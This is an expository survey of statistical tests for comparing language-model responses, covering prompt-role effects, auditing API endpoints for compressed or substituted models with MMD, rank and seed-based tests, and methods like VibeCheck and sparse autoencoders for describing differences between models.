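They chose it partly because it compares pairs of answers directly, without estimating the shape of a distribution. It also fixes the blind spot. If agreeing answers have distance 0 and opposite answers have distance 1, the example gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

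When d is one minus the cosine, this formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average embeddings. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a test meant to find out whether an online service still uses a known system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It compares average embeddings directly. It collects responses to many questions under both prompts and shuffles them only within each question, so that differences between the questions don't add noise.

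### Eight roles and nine models

Rauba and colleagues tested their method on a healthcare question prefixed with "Act as" and a role. They expected four medical roles (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) not to change the responses, and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the AI conference NeurIPS) to change them. The table shows how many roles in each group had a significant effect.

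| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| SmolLM 135M | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The paper's conclusion that smaller models are less robust than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, matched GPT-3.5 exactly and did better than GPT-4. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt may have ignored the roles, or their responses may have varied so much that the test had little power. As *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) points out, an effect that is significant in one model and not in another doesn't show that the two models differ. That requires testing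 the difference between the two effects.

The number of tests is also a problem, because about 3.6 of the 72 would come out significant by chance if no role had any effect. In fact 18 were significant, so some of the effects are surely real, but the table doesn't make clear which. The strictest standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0007 here. Only two results had a p-value below even 0.001, both for the comedian (with GPT-4 and with Llama). Rauba and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests, but the stars in their table mark uncorrected p-values.

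For GPT-4, the doctor role had an effect size of 0.22 and the comedian role 0.32, but only the comedian role's effect was significant. Small samples give a divergence well above zero even when nothing has changed, so these figures don't show that the doctor role had two-thirds of the comedian role's effect.

Longer prompts made the roles harder to detect. With 600 tokens of prompt, three of the four medical roles were significant and the comedian was not, which did not match the expected pattern. With 900 tokens, none of the eight roles was significant.

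### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A second experiment has a clearer standard for when the advice should change. The prompt describes a patient (age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and so on) and asks for advice on heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Some edits to the prompt, such as a new name, shouldn't affect the advice, but it should change after others, such as a new cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group.

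Each edit gets its own p-value. At any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of relevant edits that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of irrelevant edits that it flags. A good model has a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. The best model depended on the threshold, with Phi-3 performing best at a false positive rate of 1% and Mistral 7B at 5%.

This design is useful because the evaluator decides in advance what ought to change. But it checks only whether the responses differ, so a model that gives both patients wrong advice can get a perfect score as long as the wrong advice differs. The score also depends on the test's statistical power as well as the model's behavior, so a model whose responses to the same prompt vary widely will seem insensitive to cholesterol.

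The same test can hold the prompt fixed and swap the model. With GPT-4 as the reference, only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave significantly different responses. Rauba and colleagues describe this as a measure of alignment between models, but a failure to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence of agreement. (More sensitive tests of whether two models are identical use tokens.)

### The same test with BLEU and with other encoders

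Rauba and colleagues write that a significant result "implies a detectable shift in meaning", but their appendix gives reasons to doubt this. They repeated the role experiment with BLEU, which only matches words, instead of embedding similarity, and also with three encoders other than OpenAI's ada-002. A dagger marks p-values below 0.05.

| Role | BLEU | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
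| Doctor | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.07† | 0.07† | 0.03† |
| Nurse | 0.40† | 0.20 | 0.03† | 0.03† | 0.02† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05† | 0.04† | 0.02† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09† | 0.08† | 0.05† |
| Comedian | 0.65† | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.31† | 0.23† |
| Robot from the future | 0.30† | 0.26† | 0.04† | 0.04† | 0.05† |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.26 | 0.28† | 0.14† | 0.13† | 0.13† |
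| Child | 0.66† | 0.33† | 0.48† | 0.41† | 0.35† |

The comedian was significant with BLEU but not with ada-002. However, the ada-002 column repeats the GPT-3.5 results, and the comedian was significant with the same encoder on GPT-4, so word matching isn't the only way to detect the change. The nurse was also significant with BLEU. Rauba and colleagues caution against BLEU because it works on text and is sensitive to small changes.

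Although BLEU doesn't represent meaning, it matched the paper's expectations on six of the eight roles, more than three of the four encoders did. Ada-002 matched them on seven, but the other three encoders matched them on only four each because they flagged all eight roles.

Changing the distance measure has a similar effect. In another comparison in the appendix, the Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged only two of the eight roles, the reviewer and the child, while the energy distance flagged all eight. The paper calls the significance decisions comparatively consistent across measures, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

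The effect sizes were more consistent across encoders. The child and the comedian had the largest effects with all three other encoders, several times those of any medical role. The robot was an exception, since its effect with Jasper and Stella was no larger than the doctor's.

The universal significance has two possible explanations. The medical roles may really change the advice (a nurse might refer the patient to a doctor more often), in which case ada-002 missed it. Or the roles may change only the tone, length or layout, which embeddings also record to varying degrees. The p-values are consistent with both explanations, so someone has to read the responses to find out which is right. The test detects a change beyond the random variation of sampling, but whether that change is one of meaning depends entirely on the representation. An evaluator who cares about one aspect of meaning can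 replace the cosine with a label, and the shuffling still works.

### How much do responses vary without any real change?

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the two output distributions are exactly equal. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the token probabilities a little, so with enough samples a sensitive test will reject it nearly every time. It therefore helps to know how large an ordinary difference is.

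Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, had four OpenAI models write 100 replies to each of 61 chat messages from pairs of people solving science problems together. When the models saw only the message, replies from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, while replies from different models averaged 0.44 to 0.60. The median similarity between replies written with and without the earlier conversation in the prompt was about 0.40 to 0.45. On this task, switching models or adding the conversation therefore changed the replies far more than rerunning the same model on the same prompt did.

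Such comparisons are misleading when the two numbers measure different things. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) put 15 questions about bird flu to two models, 30 times each. It also tested each question with five other framings, such as "think step by step" or "start with a prior belief", again 30 times each. On a scale where 0.5 means a cosine of zero, GPT-5's repeated answers scored 0.932 and its answers across the five framings scored 0.962. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that GPT-5 was more consistent across different framings than when asked the same question repeatedly.

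The first score, however, averages over pairs of single answers, while the second compares averages of 30 answers, in which most of the random variation cancels out. If N answers have an average cosine of c with one another, two such averages from the same prompt should have a cosine of about

$$\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}$$

GPT-5's score of 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864, so two averages of 30 answers to the same prompt should have a cosine of about 0.995. If answers to the reframed questions vary about as much, the averages for different framings should also have a cosine of about 0.995 if framing has no effect. Their actual cosine was 0.924. For Gemini 3 Flash, the expected cosine was 0.998 and the actual one was 0.932. So the framings shifted both models' answers, though "start with a prior belief" is more than a harmless rewording.

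Consistent output across repeated runs of one prompt also doesn't guarantee the same output when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from the same data and found that two similar prompts could produce different selections, each very stable across runs. According to the paper, the two prompts did differ slightly in emphasis.

### Is the change larger than a harmless rewording would cause?

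In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show the problem by asking a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. The probability of "yes" was about 0.870 with "RA Fisher" and about 0.948 with "R.A. Fisher". They drew 168,700 responses to each version, but by the formula above, about 210 per version would usually be enough for a test to correctly find a significant difference, even though no user would care about it.

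Their solution is a composite null hypothesis, which covers a whole set of acceptable distributions instead of one. The evaluator writes a set of harmless rewordings and samples r responses to each of m of them. With p̂ⱼ for the share of "yes" under rewording j and p̂′ for the share under the new prompt, the test statistic is

$$T=\min_{j}\,|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis only if T exceeds a threshold ε, so the new prompt must differ from every rewording by more than ε. Suppose four rewordings of the question about the brother give "lend" shares of 66%, 69%, 73% and 76%, and ε is 5 points. A new prompt with a share of 78% is only 2 points from the nearest rewording, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. It does reject it for a new prompt with a share of 55%, which is 11 points from the nearest rewording.

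In the Fisher example, the rewordings added "Professor", spelled out "Ronald" or replaced "statistician" with "biostatistician". The test then rarely flagged the full stops, but it did detect the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough samples, the smaller change to "geneticist".

The mathematics guaranteed the intended 10% error rate only for samples of at least two million responses. The whole experiment used over 20 million, which took about 100 hours on one processor and cost about $200 for one-word answers from a small model. The theory so far covers only yes-or-no answers, not free text. The method also can't detect a real effect that stays within the range produced by the rewordings. If an instruction raised the share from 66% to 76% under every wording, the test would classify it as harmless.

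Another approach is to set a tolerance for how much change is acceptable. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does this to compare a changed model with the original. Its test scores both models' responses for a chosen behavior, one prompt at a time, and raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the difference exceeds the tolerance. This approach doesn't need rewordings, but someone has to justify the tolerance.

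In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions with the effect of paraphrasing a single sentence. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. Because the two rates are so close, the first is weak evidence of gender bias.

They then repeated an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, with edits to the patient's gender or writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect exceeded the variation from sampling alone. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases. Across all five measures, only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction. All 5 involved the same small model and an edit that added exclamations and words like "really".

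The paraphrases have to change about as much text as the edit under study. On one of the medical questions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A one-word edit will therefore look harmless if it is compared with heavy paraphrases.

The stricter comparison can still find real effects. When Yang, Levy and colleagues asked a model to choose between "professor" and "nurse" for a biography, changing the gender to female consistently made "professor" less likely. The shift was small, increasing the share of changed answers by only 0.7 percentage points. They detected it clearly because they had the probabilities of the two options. They note that these probabilities aren't meaningful for open-ended text, so someone evaluating long responses can't use the study's most powerful measures.

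The choice of representation also affects how much a rewording seems to matter. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same benchmark questions in 12 formats. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across formats when they scored it from token likelihoods, but only 0.005 when a model judged the written answers. Individual answers varied more than this average, and human raters marked the answers in all 12 formats as either all correct or all incorrect on 73% of questions across six benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore measure the intervention and the rewordings with the same representation.

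A simple way to make this comparison for open-ended responses is to rank effect sizes. An evaluator writes 19 harmless rewordings that change about as much text as the intervention, samples 30 responses to each, and computes every effect size against the original prompt. If the intervention were just another rewording, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect, so ranking first corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. This takes 630 responses instead of 60, and it depends on the rewordings being harmless. Any that change the meaning will make it harder for the intervention to rank first and may hide a real effect.

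## When is a token-level comparison the better one?

Some changes matter to users even when every response keeps its meaning. Many companies sell access to models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, such as Meta's Llama models. A seller can save money by compressing the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, or by quietly answering with a smaller model. The customer receives only text, but can check the service by sampling responses from it and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then running a two-sample test. The best-known tests for this compare tokens.

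### Maximum mean discrepancy and the Hamming kernel

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. As *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) explains, it turns every sample into a list of features and measures the distance between the two sides' average lists. With φ(y) for the features of response y, P for the trusted model and Q for the service, the squared version is

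$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\varphi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\varphi(y)\,\big\|^2=\bar k(P,P)+\bar k(Q,Q)-2\,\bar k(P,Q)$$

Here k is the kernel, a function that takes two responses and returns their similarity, and the bars are averages over pairs. The right-hand side uses only these similarities, so we don't have to write out the features, which may number in the millions. The kernel determines which differences affect MMD. If the kernel is the cosine of two embeddings, MMD is the last section's squared distance between average embeddings.

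The Hamming kernel ignores meaning and counts the positions where two responses have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Suppose the trusted model writes "You should save" 70% of the time and "You should invest" 30% of the time, while the service writes each half the time. If each word is a token, two responses from the trusted model share 2.58 tokens on average, two from the service share 2.5, and one from each also share 2.5. The MMD is 2.58 + 2.5 − 5 = 0.08. Subtracting the service's frequency for each token at each position from the trusted model's, squaring the differences and adding them up gives the same number, since (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08.

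The Hamming MMD therefore depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "red car" or "blue van" and another writes "red van" or "blue car", each with equal probability, the MMD is zero even though the two models never write the same thing. The kernel is also sensitive to alignment, because one extra token at the start of a response shifts all the others, and two otherwise identical texts may then match at no position.

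### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was the first paper to treat this kind of audit as a two-sample test. Models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, each for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. These included compression and watermarking, which slightly biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognize its own text.

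The median hides large differences between models. This table shows how often the test reported a difference from the original 32-bit model. The last column compares the original with itself, so any difference reported there is a false alarm.

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
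| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The test was also weak at detecting fp16, which stores each weight in 16 bits. Other standard tests detected fp16 reliably with enough samples, so the change is real, but a test using the Hamming kernel mostly fails to detect it. This weakness matters little for an audit because fp16 is a commonly accepted way to run a model.

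Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. To allow for normal practice, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven did, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon. Every endpoint from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

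### Why matching tokens reveals compression

Compressing a model by rounding its weights slightly shifts the probability of every possible next token. Suppose the original model writes "but" 60% of the time and "however" 40% at one position, while the compressed model writes each half the time. A label for the advice in the response would be the same either way, and an embedding would barely change, but the Hamming MMD increases by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Ten samples are too few to detect that one shift, but 25 prompts with 50 positions each give 1,250 places where such shifts can occur. The squared differences can't cancel out, so many tiny shifts add up to a detectable total.

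Keeping more detail doesn't always help. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts only identical responses, which in theory can detect any difference. Long responses sampled at temperature 1 are almost never identical, so it had hardly any matches to count. On the multilingual Wikipedia prompts, it detected compression and watermarking about 5% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for the Hamming kernel.

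Whole-response measures can miss compression. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the responses of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 responses from each version. Across four text encoders, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, also used simple linguistic features of the text to distinguish between models.

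This comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, which judged one response at a time, while the Hamming test pools about 250 from each side. A classifier that is right 51% of the time could still detect a change if someone pooled thousands of its judgments. But there may have been very little difference in meaning to find, since the compressed models performed almost as well as the originals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original.

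### A less favorable replication

Cai and colleagues also repeated the Hamming test on 8-bit models. For the smaller ones, its power was always below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4% less than it seems to, because that median includes changes that are easier to detect. Against 8-bit compression, Gao and colleagues found a power of 0.30 or less for three of the four smaller models in the table above.

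More seriously, the replication found that the test can miss a provider who cheats only some of the time. The test could detect 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models when they wrote every response, but its power fell to about 0.05 when they wrote only 20% of the responses and the original wrote the rest. A provider could therefore save money on a fifth of its traffic with almost no chance of being caught by this test.

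Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms, because honest providers run the same weights on different software. They mention large distances for a reputable provider, Together AI, but that is weak evidence, since Together AI passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests. Their own experiment is more convincing. They sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding and compared the responses with those from local copies of the models, and none matched exactly.

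### How much the software changes

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of inference software, the program that runs a trained model. They compared five popular programs with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference, using greedy decoding and keeping the weights, prompts, precision and graphics card the same.

The size of the effect varied widely. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems differed between programs by only 0.09 percentage points for Qwen3 30B, but by 16.6 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. With the program Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the problems. On a set of hard science questions, the text from Llama 3.1 8B under Ollama departed from the reference as early as the 12th token.

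The rounding described in the last section is part of the cause, but programs also differ in their default settings for adjusting token probabilities. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference programs, so an auditor usually can't know which one a provider uses.

Even formatting can cause a false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the Hamming test flagged Hugging Face's own service for Mistral 7B every time. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

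But a test that wrongly indicates changed weights can still detect a real problem with the service. A model that loses 16 points on mathematics is worse for the customer even if the provider is using exactly the advertised weights.

### Tests based on ranks

Zhu and colleagues' own test scores whole responses instead of matching tokens position by position. For each prompt, it takes one response from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. It then uses the local copy to compute each response's log-rank, which is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A token has rank 3 if it was the local copy's third most likely token at that point. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

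The test then ranks the service's response among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73. Over many prompts, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 when both sides run the same model, and if they cluster instead, the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses that came from a compressed model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over those shares. Against 4-bit compression, the rank test had higher average power than the Hamming test on Gemma 2 9B (0.39 against 0.21) and Mistral 7B (0.59 against 0.50), and about the same on a small Llama model. Against 8-bit compression, neither test averaged more than 0.16 on any of the three models.

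*API-TAIL* (2026) goes further by allowing for settings that honest providers choose without disclosing them, such as the temperature or a repetition penalty. These settings make all the responses somewhat more or less probable under the claimed model, while a substitute model adds individual responses that are very improbable. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. It sets the limit on that count by running the real model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations.

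This allowance can make a test less sensitive. Once the researchers calibrated the Hamming and rank tests to accept the same configurations, both had zero power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of short responses. With 200 requests, API-TAIL had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and its false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute for the newer version of Qwen was an older version served by Qwen's developer.

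### Sharing the random seed

Much of the difficulty comes from sampling, since two honest runs produce different texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Many programs sample a token by adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the provider should have chosen.

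Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.4 for "however", 2.3 for "but" and −4 for "banana". The gap is zero if the provider's text has "however", 0.1 if it has "but" and 6.4 if it has "banana". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.1, but not plausibly one of 6.4. The test caps the largest gaps, then averages them all over many tokens.

With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about as much text as a one-page letter. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The auditor needs only one pass through each response, while the rank test needs 100 extra responses per prompt.

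However, the provider has to share its seed and sampling procedure. Greedy decoding removes this requirement because it adds no noise, but a dishonest provider could then run the real model only for requests at temperature zero. The method also doesn't settle which differences are acceptable. With one Qwen model, an honest setup using Hugging Face's software deviated about as much as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of their main baseline and say users must decide whether such a difference matters to them.

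A different shortcut works when a service reveals token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token many times and runs a permutation test on the average log-probabilities of the candidate tokens. The test doesn't use whole responses, so it measures almost nothing about meaning.

### Token kernels and embedding kernels on the same task

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of kernel. It tested five small models, each against a copy with identical weights and an added hidden system prompt, so any report of a different model was a false alarm. The tests included MMD with the Hamming kernel and MMD on embeddings.

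They also introduced a test for AI agents, models that act by calling tools such as email or calendar programs. The test gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one the model picks. The kernel is 1 if two responses to the same task use the same tool and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly flagged.

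| Hidden system prompt | Hamming kernel | Rank test | Embeddings | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| All 15 tests | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A single space made the Hamming test flag three of the five models. The embeddings were much less sensitive to such changes, as expected if they mostly capture meaning. Their two false alarms with the customer-service instructions may reflect real changes in what the models said.

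A test can also avoid false alarms by rarely detecting anything. Wang and colleagues compared 36 models in all 630 pairs, and the Hamming, rank and tool-choice tests each distinguished every pair. They didn't include the embedding test in that comparison, so it isn't clear how much power that test loses in reducing false alarms.

The test with the fewest false alarms compares which tools a model picks, and each pick is a label for a whole response rather than a token. It works because developers train tool preferences into the weights, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. But it is no better at catching a provider who substitutes another model only part of the time. The test failed to detect GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o once the real GPT-4o answered half of the requests.

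Of nine commercial endpoints, the Hamming test accepted one as genuine, the rank test accepted two, and the tool-choice test accepted seven. Nobody outside the providers knows which endpoints are genuine. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests hidden system prompts, and the Hamming test rejected all five.

### The same model, or the same message?

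Token comparisons are best for checking whether a service runs the same model in the same configuration, while whole-response comparisons are best for checking whether the content of its responses differs. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) makes a similar distinction between its own scores. A score based on token likelihoods flagged a change of temperature in every session, so it tests the exact configuration, while scores from classifiers test which model is answering. An engineer who needs reproducible results would want the temperature alarms, but an auditor who cares only about the model would count them as errors.

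A difference in tokens does not show whether the meaning differs. Gao and colleagues' audit included HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose answers a computer can check. On 20 of these problems, the test flagged both Fireworks' and Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B endpoints every time. The original weights produced correct programs 67% of the time, compared with 68% for Fireworks' version and 6% for Perplexity's, so the test did not distinguish an endpoint that had lost no quality from one that had lost nearly all of it. The 16-bit copy, which the audit counts as legitimate, produced correct programs only 39% of the time.

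As with KL divergence, a real difference in meaning always shows up in the token distributions. But a token test may still miss the difference if it has too few samples or uses the wrong kernel.

The size of the MMD is somewhat more informative than whether the test passed or failed. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, it explained 39% of the variation in the gap between their HumanEval scores, but it didn't show which of the two was better. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest treating a large MMD as a reason to examine the responses by hand. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers, an evaluator could follow a failed token test with a second test that compares labels for what users care about, such as the advice given.

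## How can a difference between two sets of responses be put into words?

A distance between embeddings can show that two sets of responses differ, but a developer can't tell from an effect size of 0.3 whether the model has become ruder or started adding disclaimers. People who read the responses to find out may not agree on what to look for. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare model outputs, had no shared definition of similarity between texts. One described asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether the stories counted as similar. A description like "the dog is always called Fido" is more useful here than a number, because the reader can decide whether it matters.

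### Asking a model what differs

The system in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong et al., 2022) compares two collections of text by searching for a description, such as "is military-related", that is true of more texts in one collection than in the other. A follow-up by the same group, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), directs the search towards a stated goal. In both papers, a language model reads a sample of the texts and proposes descriptions, and a second step checks them.

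The check has to use responses that the proposer hasn't seen, because a model asked for differences will nearly always offer some. Suppose both sets come from the same model, and 20 pairs of responses are compared on ten unrelated traits, each equally likely to favor either set in any pair. The chance that at least one trait favors the same set in 15 or more pairs is about one in three. A proposer that reads the 20 pairs will tend to pick that trait, and only fresh pairs can show that the difference was due to chance.

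Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system of this kind for comparing two models:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five at a time, and proposes traits on which they differ, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly.
2. Two cheaper models act as judges. For each trait and each new pair, they decide which response ranks higher. The score is 1 if it is the first model's, −1 if it is the second's, and 0 for a tie.
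3. The system drops traits on which the judges barely agree or the two models barely differ.
4. A simple classifier uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then looks for new traits in the pairs that the classifier got wrong, and the cycle repeats, usually for three rounds.

A trait's separability is its average score across pairs of responses. If one model's response is funnier in 40 of 100 pairs, the other's is funnier in 15, and neither is funnier in 45, the separability of humor is (40 − 15)/100 = 0.25.

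To see whether the traits match what people notice, Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier study in which 200 annotators compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the annotators' ten conclusions, such as ChatGPT's formal tone and lack of personal anecdotes. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, and that ChatGPT answers only the literal question, while people also address what the asker may have meant. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o is bad at noticing weaknesses that GPT models share.

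VibeCheck also compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The traits found in the data identified the right model in 80% of pairs and predicted the users' votes in 61%, where guessing would get 50%. A generic list of ten traits that GPT-4o wrote in advance identified the model in only 72% of pairs but predicted votes equally well (61%).

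On two other tasks, the traits predicted preferences less accurately than always guessing the model that won more often. For news summaries, the traits were right 61% of the time, but one of the two models won 71% of the comparisons. For math problems, the figures were 73% and 76%. Another limitation is that the preferences on these tasks came from model judges, not people.

A single separability score can describe very different traits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) splits it into how often a description applies and how often it then points to the right model. If n₊ of n held-out pairs fit the description and n₋ show the reverse, then

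$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_{+}+n_{-}}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_{+}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}$$

and separability is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Humor in the example above has a frequency of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.73. A refusal to give opinions that occurs in 25 of 100 pairs, always from the same model, has a frequency of 0.25 and an accuracy of 1. Both traits have a separability of 0.25, but a developer would probably investigate the refusals first.

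*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter check. It groups related prompts, and a model typically reads 20 pairs of responses from one group before proposing a description of how the two versions differ. A second model reads a single unlabeled, held-out response and scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of one version or the other. The AUROC of these scores measures how well the description separates the versions. Repeating the test on other groups of prompts shows whether the side effect is general or limited to certain topics, such as medical questions.

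### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A proposer can miss a difference because it reads only a small sample or because the difference doesn't strike it as interesting. A sparse autoencoder checks every response for tens of thousands of features. It is a small neural network that works on the internal numbers of a language model. As that model reads a token, it produces a list of numbers x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list a, then tries to rebuild x from it:

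$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is close to x while nearly all of a stays at zero. As a result, each entry of a tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels each entry based on ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned these features into embeddings with named entries. Llama 3.3 70B processes each response, whichever model generated it, and the software records the highest activation of each of 65,536 features in the response. To compare two sets, it calculates the share of responses in each set that contain each feature and subtracts one share from the other.

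In a test where one model answered the same questions in different tones, the top features usually matched the known difference, but some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, the method returned a feature labelled as question-and-answer transitions in educational content. In comparisons of real models, a language model therefore relabelled the top 200 features and summarized them as up to ten hypotheses. A judge then checked every response for each hypothesis.

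A comparison of Grok-4 with nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. For example, given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket", it pointed out that the riddle mentioned no basket. A second comparison was between LLaVA-Next, a model trained to handle images, and Vicuna, the text model it was built from. LLaVA-Next added stray remarks with words like "nobody" or "everybody" 8.6 points more often, a difference few people would think to put on a checklist.

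The hypotheses from the features described larger differences on average than those from a language model that read pairs of responses directly, and they took between an eighth and a half as many tokens to produce. The reduction in tokens is greatest when many models are compared, because the software can reuse each response's features in every comparison. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* argues that a well-prompted language model can perform about as well, so the advantage may depend on how good the prompts are.

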